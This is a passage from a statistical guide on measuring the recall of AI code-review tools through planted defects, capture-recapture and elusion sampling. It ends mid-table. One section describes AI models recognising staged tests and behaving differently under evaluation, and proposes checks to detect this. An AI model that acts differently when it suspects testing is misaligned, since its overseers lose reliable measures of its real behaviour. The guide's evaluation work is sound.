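Seeding defects avoids some of these problems. The team knows about every planted defect, and if the defects are new, no model has been trained on their fixes. Planted defects also allow a fair comparison between the tool and human reviewers, because neither determined which defects are on the list.

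The idea came from Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, in the early 1970s. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, explains that the idea adapts a method for counting wild animals. Biologists can add marked fish to a lake and later catch a sample. If they catch half of the marked fish, they have probably caught about half of the unmarked ones too.

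For a review tool, let S be the number of planted defects and s the number of those that the tool finds. Let N be the unknown number of natural defects and n the number of those that it finds. If both kinds are equally hard to find, the tool should find about the same share of each:

n ÷ N ≈ s ÷ S

Rearranging this gives an estimate of the number of natural defects:

N ≈ n × S ÷ s

Suppose the tool reviews 650 recent changes and finds one confirmed defect in each of 52. Its finding rate is 8%, the same as the human baseline. The team also plants 40 defects in copies of some of the changes, and the tool finds 26. Its recall on planted defects is 65%, with a 95% interval from about 50% to 78%.

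The estimated number of natural defects is 52 × 40 ÷ 26, or 80. The tool therefore probably missed about 28 of them, or about a third, even though its finding rate matched the human baseline. Dividing 52 by each end of the recall interval gives a range of 67 to 105 for the total number of natural defects. Chance also affects the number of findings, and allowing for that would make the range about a fifth wider.

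The estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. The Air Force report gives an example of a program with 80 natural errors and 20 planted ones, in which a programmer finds 25 errors in total. If five of the 25 are planted, the formula gives exactly 80 natural errors. If six are planted, it gives 63, and if four are, it gives 105. The report also describes a modified formula that works even when nobody finds any planted errors, where the simple version would divide by zero.

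The team can give the same 40 changes to human reviewers. If they find 22 defects, their recall is 55%, and the old baseline of 8% implies that about 14.5% of past changes were defective. The team can then use a measured recall instead of a guess from the published literature, though its interval is wide (40% to 69%) and reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully than usual. Capture-recapture estimates the total in a similar way, but without planted defects.

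### Whether planted defects are as hard to find as natural ones

If planted defects are easier to find than natural ones, the test overestimates the tool's recall on natural defects. Suppose the tool finds 65% of the planted defects but only 40% of the natural ones. If it found 52 natural defects, there are 130 in total and it missed 78. Using the 65% rate, we would wrongly estimate that there are 80 and that it missed 28.

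*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that planted and natural errors are roughly similar overall, using 17 Pascal programs that different people wrote to do the same job. The researchers produced 408 versions with one planted error each and measured how long each version ran before it failed. Both kinds of error ranged from easy to very hard to find, which supports the assumption. But errors of the same type varied a lot in difficulty, so planting the right types doesn't guarantee the right difficulty. The results may also differ for code review, because an error that rarely makes a program fail can be obvious to someone who reads the code.

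*Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults* compared faults planted by four automatic tools with a collection of real faults. The best tool's faults behaved like 76% of the real ones, and the worst tool's like only 10%. Similar-looking code was a poor guide to similar behaviour, so a realistic-looking planted defect can still be a poor substitute for a natural one.

The most realistic approach is probably to copy mistakes that people have made. The team can take a past defect, preferably one that escaped review, and make the same mistake in new code. The planted defects should have about the same mix of types, severities and change sizes as the natural ones. The number in each change should also be realistic, because of count bias.

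Asking a language model to invent defects is faster, but Jai notes that one vendor did this without evidence that the invented defects resemble real ones. If the same model powers the review tool, the tool may be unusually good or bad at finding those defects.

A second engineer should check each planted defect. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, explains that some edits don't change a program's behaviour and others are so obvious that almost any test would catch them. If four of the 40 planted defects are harmless and the tool ignored them, its recall is 26 out of 36, or 72%. The chapter calls the assumptions behind estimates of the remaining faults "troubling", but says a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess.

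The team can also use its replay of old defects to test the assumption. The tool found 65% of the planted defects, 68% of the old defects that reviewers had caught and 40% of the old defects that they had missed. The planted defects therefore seem about as hard for the tool to find as those that reviewers usually catch. If many of the natural defects are more like the ones reviewers missed, the true total is higher than 80.

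### How many defects to plant

The table shows how precision improves if the tool always finds 65% of the planted defects. The last column gives the estimated number of natural defects when the tool has found 52 of them.

| Planted defects | 95% interval for recall | Estimated natural defects |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43% to 82% | 64 to 120 |
| 40 | 50% to 78% | 67 to 105 |
| 100 | 55% to 74% | 71 to 94 |
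| 200 | 58% to 71% | 73 to 89 |
| 400 | 60% to 70% | 75 to 86 |

Forty defects are enough to distinguish a tool with 65% recall from one with 30%, but not from one with 55%. For most teams, about 100 is a reasonable target. Beyond that, unrealistic defects are likely to cause a larger error than chance does. If the team wants a separate figure for serious defects or for each programming language, it needs about 100 defects in each group.

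### Removing planted defects safely

The greatest danger of seeding is that a planted defect reaches production. Testers usually don't know which faults were planted, as Cameron (2013) explains in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, so they can't be responsible for removing them. One person outside the review should keep a list of every planted defect and its exact location.

The safest approach is to plant defects only in copies that nobody can merge. An AI tool can review the copy at any time, so the real change never needs to contain the defect. Afterwards, the team deletes the copies and searches the production code for each planted defect. The same rule applies to audit evidence and legal documents, where a planted error in the real file could mislead a client or a court.

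In the experiment with Pascal programs, a planted error occasionally corrected a natural one. If the team plants defects in copies, it can run the tool on both the original and the altered copy to see which findings the planted defect caused. It should leave findings in the copies out of its control charts, since they would artificially raise the finding rate.

### A test with 27 planted defects

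A study from June 2026 shows how much the choice of defects affects the result. Nam, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation*, planted 27 defects, one at a time, in temporary copies of AI-written medical manuscripts and related files. They asked a general-purpose language model to list every problem it could find, and it found 11 of the planted defects.

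| Type of defect | Planted | Found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Citations and references | 3 | 1 |
| Numbers and arithmetic | 3 | 2 |
| Conclusions that go beyond the study design | 1 | 1 |
| Reporting requirements | 6 | 5 |
| Style and analysis code | 14 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 11 |

The model's overall recall was 41%, but 14 of the 27 defects were in the style and code group. Nine of those were matters of style, such as too many dashes, which many reviewers wouldn't consider errors. The other five were in analysis code. Outside this group, the model found 9 of 13 defects, or 69%.

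Some of the tests were also impossible to pass. The model read only the text of the manuscript, so it couldn't see a duplicate entry in the separate reference file or most of the defects in the analysis code. A low score on these tests shows that the model needs access to more files, but it doesn't show that the model would overlook defects it could see.

Nam and colleagues also ran a set of simple automatic checks, which found all 27 defects and raised no false alarms about them on the clean copies. The researchers had written the checks to detect these kinds of defect, which makes the result less impressive. The 27 defects came from only 17 designs, some of which the researchers used in several manuscripts, and the model had a single attempt with one prompt. The study is therefore better evidence about which types of defect a text-only reviewer misses than about its overall recall.

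A team that plants defects should report recall for each type, then weight the results by how common each type is in its own work, as it does when adjusting a baseline for case mix. If only 10% of natural defects concerned style or code, overall recall based on the figures here would be about 64% rather than 41%.

### Fake weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have tested human screeners with a form of seeding for more than 25 years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported on the US Federal Aviation Administration's plans for *threat image projection*, in which a computer randomly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them.

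Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, explain that threat image projection systems typically add a fake item to 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports something suspicious, the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake item, in case there is also a real one. The fake items are also meant to counteract the low-prevalence effect by making threats less rare.

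The same worry about realism came up at the start. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed an experiment to compare screeners' performance on fake images and real threats. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners at one airport later judged about a third of the images unrealistic, and another study found that scores on fake and real items correlated in one data set but not in a second.

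Buser and colleagues studied 728 screeners at a European airport who were shown 1.2 million fake items over four years. They compared the screeners' scores on these items with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who noticed more of the fake items also tended to do better in the covert tests. This is good evidence that planted items can measure real performance even if some look artificial, although the study was of people looking at images, not AI tools reading code.

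The researchers also calculated how many fake items it takes to compare screeners. With about 100 each, the scores had a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. A standard formula predicts the reliability with k times as many items, where r is the original reliability:

new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

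An airport would need about 3.9 times as many items, roughly 390 per screener, to reach 0.9, which the researchers consider ideal when the scores affect someone's job. A team that tests a single tool has nothing to rank it against, so the interval around the tool's recall is more useful.

The figure of 100 items holds only if screeners miss more than 10% of them on average, because very easy items don't separate good screeners from poor ones. Planted defects have the same limitation, so a tool that finds 39 of 40 obvious mistakes may still be bad at finding subtle ones.

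*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends a large collection of images that represents the items screeners need to detect. The airport in the later study had about 1,000 images for each type of X-ray machine and replaced at least 10% of them every year. A software team should replace its planted defects too. If engineers keep testing the tool on the same 40 defects and adjusting its instructions until it finds them, its score will rise even if it gets no better at finding others.

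### When a tool recognises the test

A review tool may be able to tell planted defects from real ones, for example because the defect has nothing to do with the purpose of the change or because the code is in a folder called "review-test". If the tool examines such changes more thoroughly, its recall will be higher in the test than in normal use. Its recall could also be lower if it dismisses the defect as a deliberate exercise.

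In 2026, AI developers and outside evaluators reported that recent models often suspect they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in normal use harder to predict. Much of this evidence comes from safety evaluations that put models in staged situations. It is less clear how often a model would recognise an ordinary code change as a test, or how that would affect its recall.

A team can check whether its planted defects stand out by showing an engineer 40 pairs of changes, each pair containing one planted and one natural defect, and asking which defect was planted. Someone who guesses will get about 20 right and has only about a 2% chance of getting 27 or more. The team can put the same question to the model behind the review tool. If the model can identify the planted defects, the team should make them less conspicuous, even though the model might not notice the difference during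 a normal review.

The team can also run the same unaltered changes through the test setup and the normal one. If the tool reports defects in 8% of 1,000 changes in normal use but in 12% of the same changes in the test setup, the setup may be affecting its behaviour. A model's answers can also vary between runs, so the team should first repeat the normal run to see how much the results differ by chance. If the difference between the two setups is larger than that, the team should put the copies through the normal review queue, with ordinary names and authors, while a separate system that the tool can't see prevents anyone from merging them.

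## Estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers

Without planting any defects, a team can estimate how many its reviewers missed. Two reviewers check the same work separately, and the team counts the defects that both found. The larger the overlap, the fewer defects probably remain. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and seeding is a version of it in which planted defects replace the second reviewer's findings. As Briand and colleagues point out, the method doesn't need historical data, which an organisation may lack.

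### From marked animals to shared defects

Capture-recapture, like seeding, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose biologists catch and mark 100 deer, then later catch 80 deer and find that 20 of them are marked. The 100 marked deer are probably about a quarter of the population, so there are about 400 deer.

Let n₁ be the size of the first catch, n₂ the size of the second, m the number of animals in both and N the unknown total. The share of marked animals should be about the same in the second catch as in the population:

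m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N

Rearranging this gives the *Lincoln-Petersen estimate*:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

For a review tool, the two catches are two lists of confirmed defects. Suppose the tool and a person separately review the same 500 code changes, none of which has more than one defect. The tool finds 48 defects, the person finds 40, and 30 are on both lists. The estimated total is 48 × 40 ÷ 30, or 64.

| | Found by the person | Missed by the person | Total |
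|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the tool | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Missed by the tool | 10 | 6 (estimated) | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 24 | 64 |

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the formula from a table like this one. If the two reviewers are independent, the tool finds the same share of the defects the person missed as of the defects the person found. Of the defects the person found, the tool found 30 and missed 10, a ratio of three to one. It found 18 of the defects the person missed, so by the same ratio it should have missed 6.

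The tool found 30 of the 40 defects the person found, so its estimated recall is 75%. The person found 30 of the 48 defects the tool found, so the person's estimated recall is 62.5%.

The tool found defects at a higher rate (9.6%) than the person (8%, the same as the human baseline), so the rates alone couldn't have shown that the tool misses any. The team can use the overlap to estimate human recall, which they previously had to assume.

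### Chapman's correction

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is unreliable when the numbers are small, and it fails if the lists have no defects in common, because it then divides by zero. In 1951 Douglas Chapman published a corrected version:

N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

In the example this gives 63.8, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more if one reviewer finds five defects and the other four. With two defects in common, the original formula gives a total of 10 and Chapman's gives 9. With one in common, they give 20 and 14. With none, the original would divide by zero and Chapman's gives 29. Because a single match can change the estimate this much, a team shouldn't calculate a separate estimate for each code change.

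Chapman's estimate also has a standard formula for its variance:

variance ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) × (n₁ − m) × (n₂ − m) ÷ ((m + 1)² × (m + 2))

For the 500 changes, the variance is 11.8 and the standard error is 3.4. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 57 to 71, but the two reviewers have already found 58 different defects, so the total must be at least 58. The interval for the tool's recall, based on 30 of 40 defects, is 60% to 86%.

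### When both reviewers find the easy defects

Now suppose the 500 changes really contain 85 defects. Of these, 64 are fairly easy to find, and the other 21 are so subtle that neither the tool nor the person finds any of them. The tool still finds 48, the person still finds 40, and 30 are on both lists, so the estimate is still 64.

The tool's real recall is 48 ÷ 85, or 56%, rather than 75%. The person's is 47%, and 27 defects, rather than six, were missed by both reviewers. The interval of 57 to 71 doesn't include the true total of 85 because it allows only for chance. Having the same two reviewers check more changes would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

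The estimated recall of 75% covers only the defects that the person found. It has the same weakness as replaying old reviews, since defects that people catch may also be easier for the tool to find.

### The assumptions and the direction of each error

The estimate depends on four assumptions. The table shows what happens to the estimated total when each one fails.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Estimated total |
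|---|---|---|
| The reviewers are independent | One sees the other's comments | Too low |
| The reviewers are independent | They look for different kinds of defects | Too high |
| All defects are equally easy to find | The same defects are hard for both reviewers | Too low |
| The team matches findings correctly | It counts one defect as two | Too high |
| The team matches findings correctly | It counts two defects as one | Too low |
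| Every finding is real | One reviewer reports a false defect | Too high |

The estimate assumes that the two reviews are independent, which requires that the person not see the tool's comments. If reading them leads the person to find 12 more of the defects the tool found, the person's list grows to 52 and the overlap to 42. The estimated total then drops to 59 and the tool's estimated recall rises to 81%, even though the tool's findings are the same.

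The opposite problem occurs when two methods rarely find the same items. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, describe an earlier attempt to count the citations in mathematics textbooks by searching for labels and for names. An author can cite a theorem by either one alone, so just 21.4% of the citations by label also turned up in the search by name. This low overlap makes the estimated total too high. The estimate would also be too high for a review tool that specialises in security and a person who looks only for logic errors.

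**Equal difficulty.** The estimate allows for reviewers with different abilities and for defects that vary in difficulty for one of them. It is too low when defects that are hard for one reviewer also tend to be hard for the other, as in the example with 85 defects.

Two reviewers may describe the same defect differently or point to different lines. If the team fails to recognise 5 of the 30 shared defects as matches, the overlap drops to 25, the estimated total rises to 77, and the tool's estimated recall falls to 62.5%.

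A false finding usually lengthens one list without adding to the overlap. Takamatsu and colleagues show that if one list is complete and correct, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 ÷ the precision of the other list. They compared text searches with a complete index of the dependencies between parts of a large computer-checked proof. A simple search had a precision of 81.8%, and the estimated number of dependencies was 1.22 times the true number. A better search had a precision of 87.4%, and the estimate was 1.14 times the true number. The searches' recall, 16% and 45%, didn't affect these ratios.

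The person's false findings matter more than the tool's when a team estimates the tool's recall. If 8 of the tool's 48 findings are false and none of them is on the person's list, removing them lowers the estimated total number of defects from 64 to 53 but leaves the tool's estimated recall at 30 out of 40, or 75%. If 4 of the person's 40 findings are false and the tool didn't report them, removing them raises the estimated recall to 30 out of 36, or 83%. Someone therefore has to confirm the person's findings as carefully as the tool's.

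### Chao's estimator for unequal difficulty

With more than two reviewers, the team can use the number of times that people found each defect. If many defects appear on only one list, there are probably others that nobody found. The statistician Anne Chao turned this idea into a formula in 1987:

missed defects ≈ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of defects that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found.

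The formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events happen. Suppose there are N defects and reviewers find each one λ times on average. The expected numbers are:

- found by nobody: N × e^−λ
- found once: N × λ × e^−λ
- found twice: N × λ² ÷ 2 × e^−λ

Squaring the number of defects found by exactly one reviewer and dividing by twice the number found by exactly two gives N × e^−λ, the number that nobody found. This is exact when every defect has the same λ. When some defects are harder to find than others, reviewers miss more defects than the formula predicts, so the formula gives a lower bound.

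Suppose the tool and three people find 70 different defects. Of these, 22 were found by only one reviewer, 20 by exactly two, and 28 by three or four. The formula gives 22² ÷ (2 × 20), or about 12 missed defects, for an estimated total of 82.

The *jackknife* is another estimator that can be used when some defects are harder to find than others. In its simplest form, with k reviewers, it estimates the number of missed defects as f₁ × (k − 1) ÷ k. In this example, this gives 16.5 missed defects and a total of about 86.

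Neither method can detect defects that are practically impossible for everyone. Chao's formula also fails if no defect was found by exactly two reviewers.

Two reviewers aren't enough for Chao's estimator, because the three counts they produce don't contain enough information to show that some defects are harder to find than others. In the example with 500 changes, 28 defects were on only one list and 30 were on both, so the formula gives 13 missed defects. But the formula uses a Poisson distribution, which allows for a defect to be found three or more times, and that can't happen with two reviewers. Multiplying by (k − 1) ÷ k, where k is the number of reviewers, corrects for this and gives 6.5, almost the same as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

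### Evidence from software inspections

Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced the method to software inspections in 1992. They applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs, in which inspectors had found between about 15 and 200 defects. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the study couldn't show whether the estimates were right. In later work, the researchers asked inspectors about the estimates, and the inspectors said they seemed plausible. But inspectors who overlook the same defects as their colleagues would probably find a low estimate plausible too.

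Later researchers used documents with known errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for 38 planted mistakes in an ordinary text. The standard estimate of the total was too low. It improved, but was still too low, when the researchers made separate estimates for the mistakes that more than 40% of readers had found and for the rest. When they instead separated the mistakes that only one reader had found, the estimate was too high.

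Briand and colleagues tested the method on real software requirements documents. Six to eight professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center read each document, which contained 15 to 29 known defects. These were defects that the documents' writers had made or that people had discovered later in development. The researchers then formed every possible group of two or more readers and compared each group's estimate with the true number of defects.

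With two inspectors, the median estimate was too low by 36% to 52% for the three estimators whose results varied least. With three inspectors, it was too low by 28% to 34%. With four or five inspectors, methods that allowed for unequal difficulty had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Briand and colleagues recommend using at least four inspectors, unless an organisation has shown that fewer work well in its own setting.

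Briand and colleagues found that multiplying estimates to correct a consistent underestimate didn't work. An example of this correction would be doubling the estimates from two inspectors if they are usually half the true number. The correction more than tripled the variance of the jackknife estimates from two inspectors. It also left severe underestimates too low and pushed other estimates too high.

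El-Emam and Laitenberger reached a more favourable conclusion about estimates from two inspectors. They simulated 48 situations 1,000 times each, always with 30 defects. The situations differed in the inspectors' ability, the difficulty of the defects and the number of hard ones. The table shows Chapman's estimate for two skilled inspectors who each find 72% of the easy defects and 8% of the hard ones.

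| Hard defects | Share of all defects that the two inspectors find together | Median error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 92% | 0% |
| 10 of 30 | 67% | −27% |
| 20 of 30 | 41% | −53% |

The estimate has the largest error when the inspectors miss the most defects. When the defects differed less in difficulty, with each inspector finding 48% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones, the error was only about −10% for either mixture. Large differences in the inspectors' ability caused much less error than large differences in the defects' difficulty.

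El-Emam and Laitenberger also used the estimates to decide whether a document needed another inspection. Their rule was to inspect again if the inspectors seemed to have found less than 57% of the defects, or less than 70% in a stricter version. They recommend Chapman's estimate because it can always be calculated and usually leads to better decisions than never inspecting again, but they acknowledge that decisions based on it were often less than 70% accurate. In the last row of the table, where the inspectors found 41% of the defects on average, the 57% rule led to the right decision in only 2% of the simulations.

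The two studies disagree partly because they set different standards. Briand and colleagues wanted an accurate total, while El-Emam and Laitenberger wanted decisions that were better than a poor default. A team estimating a tool's recall needs an accurate total, so the NASA results are the better guide, although they come from people reading requirements, not AI tools reading code.

*Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) reviewed the first decade of this work. Most of the studies that evaluated estimators recommended the jackknife. The review called for more practical experience with the method.

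### AI reviewers that share blind spots

Running an AI tool several times costs much less than hiring four inspectors, so a team could treat each run as a separate reviewer and estimate the total number of defects from the overlap. But the runs come from the same model, so they are likely to miss the same defects.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested how much repeated runs differ. They ran a security scanner sold by their employer, Snyk, which checks code against fixed rules, on ten small JavaScript projects and used its 44 findings as the reference list. They then had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models examine each project five times with the same instructions.

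When a configuration found a flaw on the reference list, it usually found it in all five runs. This was true of 134 of 158 such findings (85%), counting each configuration separately. The models' other reports varied much more. Of these 161 reports, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five.

Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting found the same 25 of the 44 reference flaws in every run. If a team used two of these runs for capture-recapture, it would estimate the total number of flaws as 25 × 25 ÷ 25 = 25 and conclude that the model had missed none, when it had missed 19.

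Different configurations also missed some of the same types of flaws. Four of the five found none of the reference flaws that involved improperly cleaned input, and the fifth found 20%. All five found only about half of the *path traversal* flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Combining models would have helped with other types. Two configurations missed every flaw that lets one website trigger actions on another in a user's name, while the other three found them all.

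The reference list is not a complete or independent record of the real flaws, so 25 out of 44 shouldn't be taken as the model's true recall. All the models also come from one company and are no longer the latest. But these limitations don't affect the main problem, which is that two identical lists always give an estimate of zero missed defects.

Agreement doesn't prove that a finding is real, either. In one project, all 25 model runs reported that an attacker could tamper with a database query. The flagged function only printed the query and returned an empty list, so there was nothing to attack. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar flaw that wasn't on the reference list, which the researchers think was probably real.

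Using models from several companies may reduce the problem, but probably won't eliminate it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges on 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, and the nine together were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. Judging items is a different task from finding defects, but a team that counts nine models as nine independent reviewers could easily be overcounting in the same way.

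Researchers have begun to use capture-recapture with AI reviewers anyway. VSAT, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima, estimates how complete an AI security audit of a web application is by treating several "lenses", or ways of looking at the application, as separate captures. Different lenses may help a model find different flaws, but if the same model applies all of them, they may still miss the same ones. Parit Kansal used AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in data. According to *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), the intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

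*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) interprets such an estimate more cautiously. Two automatic classifiers flagged 49 and 56 of 2,000 prediction markets, with 30 in common, and Chapman's formula gave an estimated total of 91. Classifiers that tend to make the same errors lower the estimate, so the paper uses it to diagnose a problem with the classifiers rather than to count the markets.

### A second reviewer of a different kind

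Theodoro's own study shows how much the choice of the second record matters. It concerns actions by AI agents, such as editing a database or sending a message, that are missing from every log. A separate program counted every action, so Theodoro could compare each estimate with the true count.

The experiment replayed recorded agent sessions and kept three records. Two were logs the software sent while the agents worked. The third was the *end state*, which consisted of the final data and the messages the agents had sent. In the main test, Theodoro shut down both logs' relays for 15 to 45 seconds, so both logs lost entries. The outage didn't affect the end state, but the end state missed around 40% of the actions because later actions had overwritten or undone them. On average, 6.8% of the actions in a run were in none of the three records.

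Theodoro planned 300 runs of this test and excluded 23 for technical faults. Combining the two logs into one list and comparing it with the end state gave a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of the remaining 277 runs (97%). With the two logs alone, the interval contained it in only 10 runs, and the estimates were on average about 54 actions too low, in runs of roughly 330 actions. The same outage had removed entries from both logs, so the remaining entries overlapped heavily and the logs seemed almost complete.

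If the 23 excluded runs count as failures, the success rate is 269 out of 300, or just under 90%. The interval for that rate is 86% to 93%, so it's unclear whether the method met Theodoro's target of 90%. Most exclusions occurred around when the laptop went to sleep or ran on battery, which suggests they had little to do with the method. All the runs used one test system and the same recorded sessions, so other systems could produce quite different results.

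Theodoro also simulated failures using complete logs from other sessions. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose an action if the end state couldn't show it. The 95% interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before. In another, matching entries by what the action did, rather than by an exact identifier, reduced the success rate from about 95% to 40%. Neither failure was visible in the output. Theodoro concludes that people have to check how the records are produced, because they can't tell from an estimate whether it is reliable.

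A team with a review tool should therefore choose a second reviewer that is likely to miss defects for different reasons than the tool does. A person working alone, a rule-based code checker or a set of automated tests is a better choice than another run of the same model. But if the second reviewer looks for entirely different kinds of defects, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high, so the team should count only the kinds that both could find.

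### How much dependence would change the answer

The team can't measure the dependence between two reviewers from their lists, but it can calculate how different amounts of dependence would change the estimate. A convenient measure is the *odds ratio*, which is the tool's odds of finding a defect that the person found, divided by its odds of finding one that the person missed. In the 500 changes, the tool found 30 of the person's defects and missed 10, so the first odds are 3 to 1. The ratio is 1 if the reviewers are independent and higher if they tend to find the same defects.

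The number of defects that both missed is the original estimate of six multiplied by the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Missed by both | Total | Tool's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 75% |
| 2 | 12 | 70 | 69% |
| 3 | 18 | 76 | 63% |
| 4.5 | 27 | 85 | 56% |

Theodoro made a similar calculation after seeing the results. The odds ratio between the logs and the end state was between 0.83 and 1.29 in about half of the runs, so those records were close to independent. AI models may be much less independent. In the last row of the table, the correlation between the tool's misses and the person's is 0.35, slightly lower than the average correlation of 0.39 among the nine AI judges.

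The team can use its old reviews to help choose a realistic odds ratio. In the earlier replay, the tool found 130 of the 192 defects that reviewers had caught and 24 of the 60 that had escaped review. If it found no other real defects in those changes, its list has 154 defects, and the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 192 × 154 ÷ 130, or 227. But the team already knows of 252 defects, so the estimate must be too low.

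Of those 252 defects, the reviewers and the tool both found 130, the reviewers alone found 62, the tool alone found 24, and both missed 36. The odds ratio is (130 × 36) ÷ (62 × 24), or about 3.1, and it would be higher if there were other defects that nobody has discovered. Applying this ratio to the 500 new changes gives about 19 defects that both missed and a recall of about 62% for the tool. This estimate is rough because the person who reviewed the new changes may differ from the old reviewers, but it is more realistic than the 75% we get by assuming that the two reviewers are independent.

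## Re-reviewing a sample of what the tool passed

A team can also look for missed defects directly by having people reread some of the items in which the tool found nothing. Lawyers check document review this way. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, and software often sorts them because there can be millions. To estimate what the software missed, lawyers read a random sample of the documents it rejected and scale up the result.

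### Calculating elusion and recall

*Elusion* is the share of rejected documents that are actually relevant. The calculation has three steps:

elusion = relevant documents in the sample ÷ documents in the sample

missed documents = elusion × all rejected documents

recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + missed documents)

Suppose a tool finds 80,000 relevant documents and rejects 900,000. Lawyers read 1,500 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, and 15 are relevant. Elusion is 1%, so the tool missed about 9,000 relevant documents. Its recall is 80,000 ÷ 89,000, or about 90%.

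The 95% interval for elusion is 0.6% to 1.6%. The tool therefore missed between about 5,500 and 14,800 documents, and its recall is between 84% and 94%. This estimate doesn't depend on what earlier reviewers found or on whether old work resembles new work, but it assumes that all 80,000 documents are relevant and that the readers recognise every relevant document in the sample.

Parties to a lawsuit often disagree about the size of the sample. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the plaintiffs proposed 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the defendants proposed 95% with a margin of five, according to the law firm Sidley. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal requires about 3,400 documents and the defendants' about 385. In the example above, the larger sample would put recall between 86% and 93%, and the smaller one between 77% and 96%.

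The same parties also disagreed about whether to judge the search by recall or by elusion, and this choice can matter much more than the sample size.

### Low elusion with low recall

Suppose another tool finds 1,000 relevant documents and rejects 990,000, with an elusion rate of 0.2%. It has missed 1,980 relevant ones (0.2% of 990,000), so its recall is only 1,000 ÷ 2,980, or 34%, even though its elusion rate is a fifth of the 1% in the first example.

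Elusion is low here because relevant documents are rare. They make up 0.3% of the whole collection, so a rate of 0.2% among the rejected documents is not much of an improvement. In the first example, 9.1% of the collection was relevant, compared with 1% of the documents the tool rejected. An elusion rate means little unless people compare it with the share of relevant documents in the whole collection.

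The estimate is also less precise when relevant documents are rare. In a sample of 1,500, an elusion rate of 0.2% means three relevant documents, and the interval for recall runs from 15% to 60%. Even if the readers found none, recall could be as low as 28%.

Some agreements set a limit on elusion anyway. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the rules that the parties in *James v. Cerebras* negotiated for AI document review. They agreed to sample the documents the AI excluded, at 95% confidence with a margin of error of two points, and expected elusion of no more than 3%. In the first example, elusion of 3% would mean a recall of 75%. In the second, the tool would have missed 29,700 relevant documents and found 1,000, a recall of 3%.

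### Readers who know that the tool rejected everything

People who read an elusion sample usually know that the documents aren't supposed to be relevant. Often they also did the original review and would like to finish. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues argue in *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* that these readers have an incentive to mark few documents as relevant, because that raises the estimated recall. Consciously or not, they apply a stricter standard than they did in the original review. The low-prevalence effect could add to the problem, since people who rarely find anything tend to miss more.

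A few judgments can change estimated recall considerably. If the readers in the second example dismiss two of the three relevant documents as borderline, it rises from 34% to 60%. In the first example, dismissing seven of the 15 relevant documents would raise it only from 90% to 94%.

In the project that Harbison and colleagues studied, one request was so vague that readers could justify rejecting almost every document in the sample. Two separate groups did so, and their results implied recall of 98% and 100%.

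### Blind samples from both piles

The remedy is to mix rejected documents with ones that the review marked as relevant, remove all signs of the earlier decisions, and give the mixture to someone who took no part in the review. That person can't tell which documents the review rejected. Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024) say in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* that recall estimates are valid only if the judgments behind them are independent of the review.

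A mixed sample also reveals mistakes that an elusion test can't. In *active learning*, a common form of document review, software repeatedly shows people the documents it ranks as most likely to be relevant and learns from their decisions. The review stops when few relevant documents are left. An elusion test then samples only the documents that nobody has read, so it can't find relevant documents that a person read and wrongly marked as irrelevant.

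*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an ACEDS article by Douglas Forrest, who advises plaintiffs' lawyers, gives an invented example with five million documents. The example's sample sizes come from a 2018 court order that Maura Grossman wrote as special master, a court-appointed expert, in an antitrust case about chicken prices.

| | Marked relevant by people | Marked irrelevant by people | Never read |
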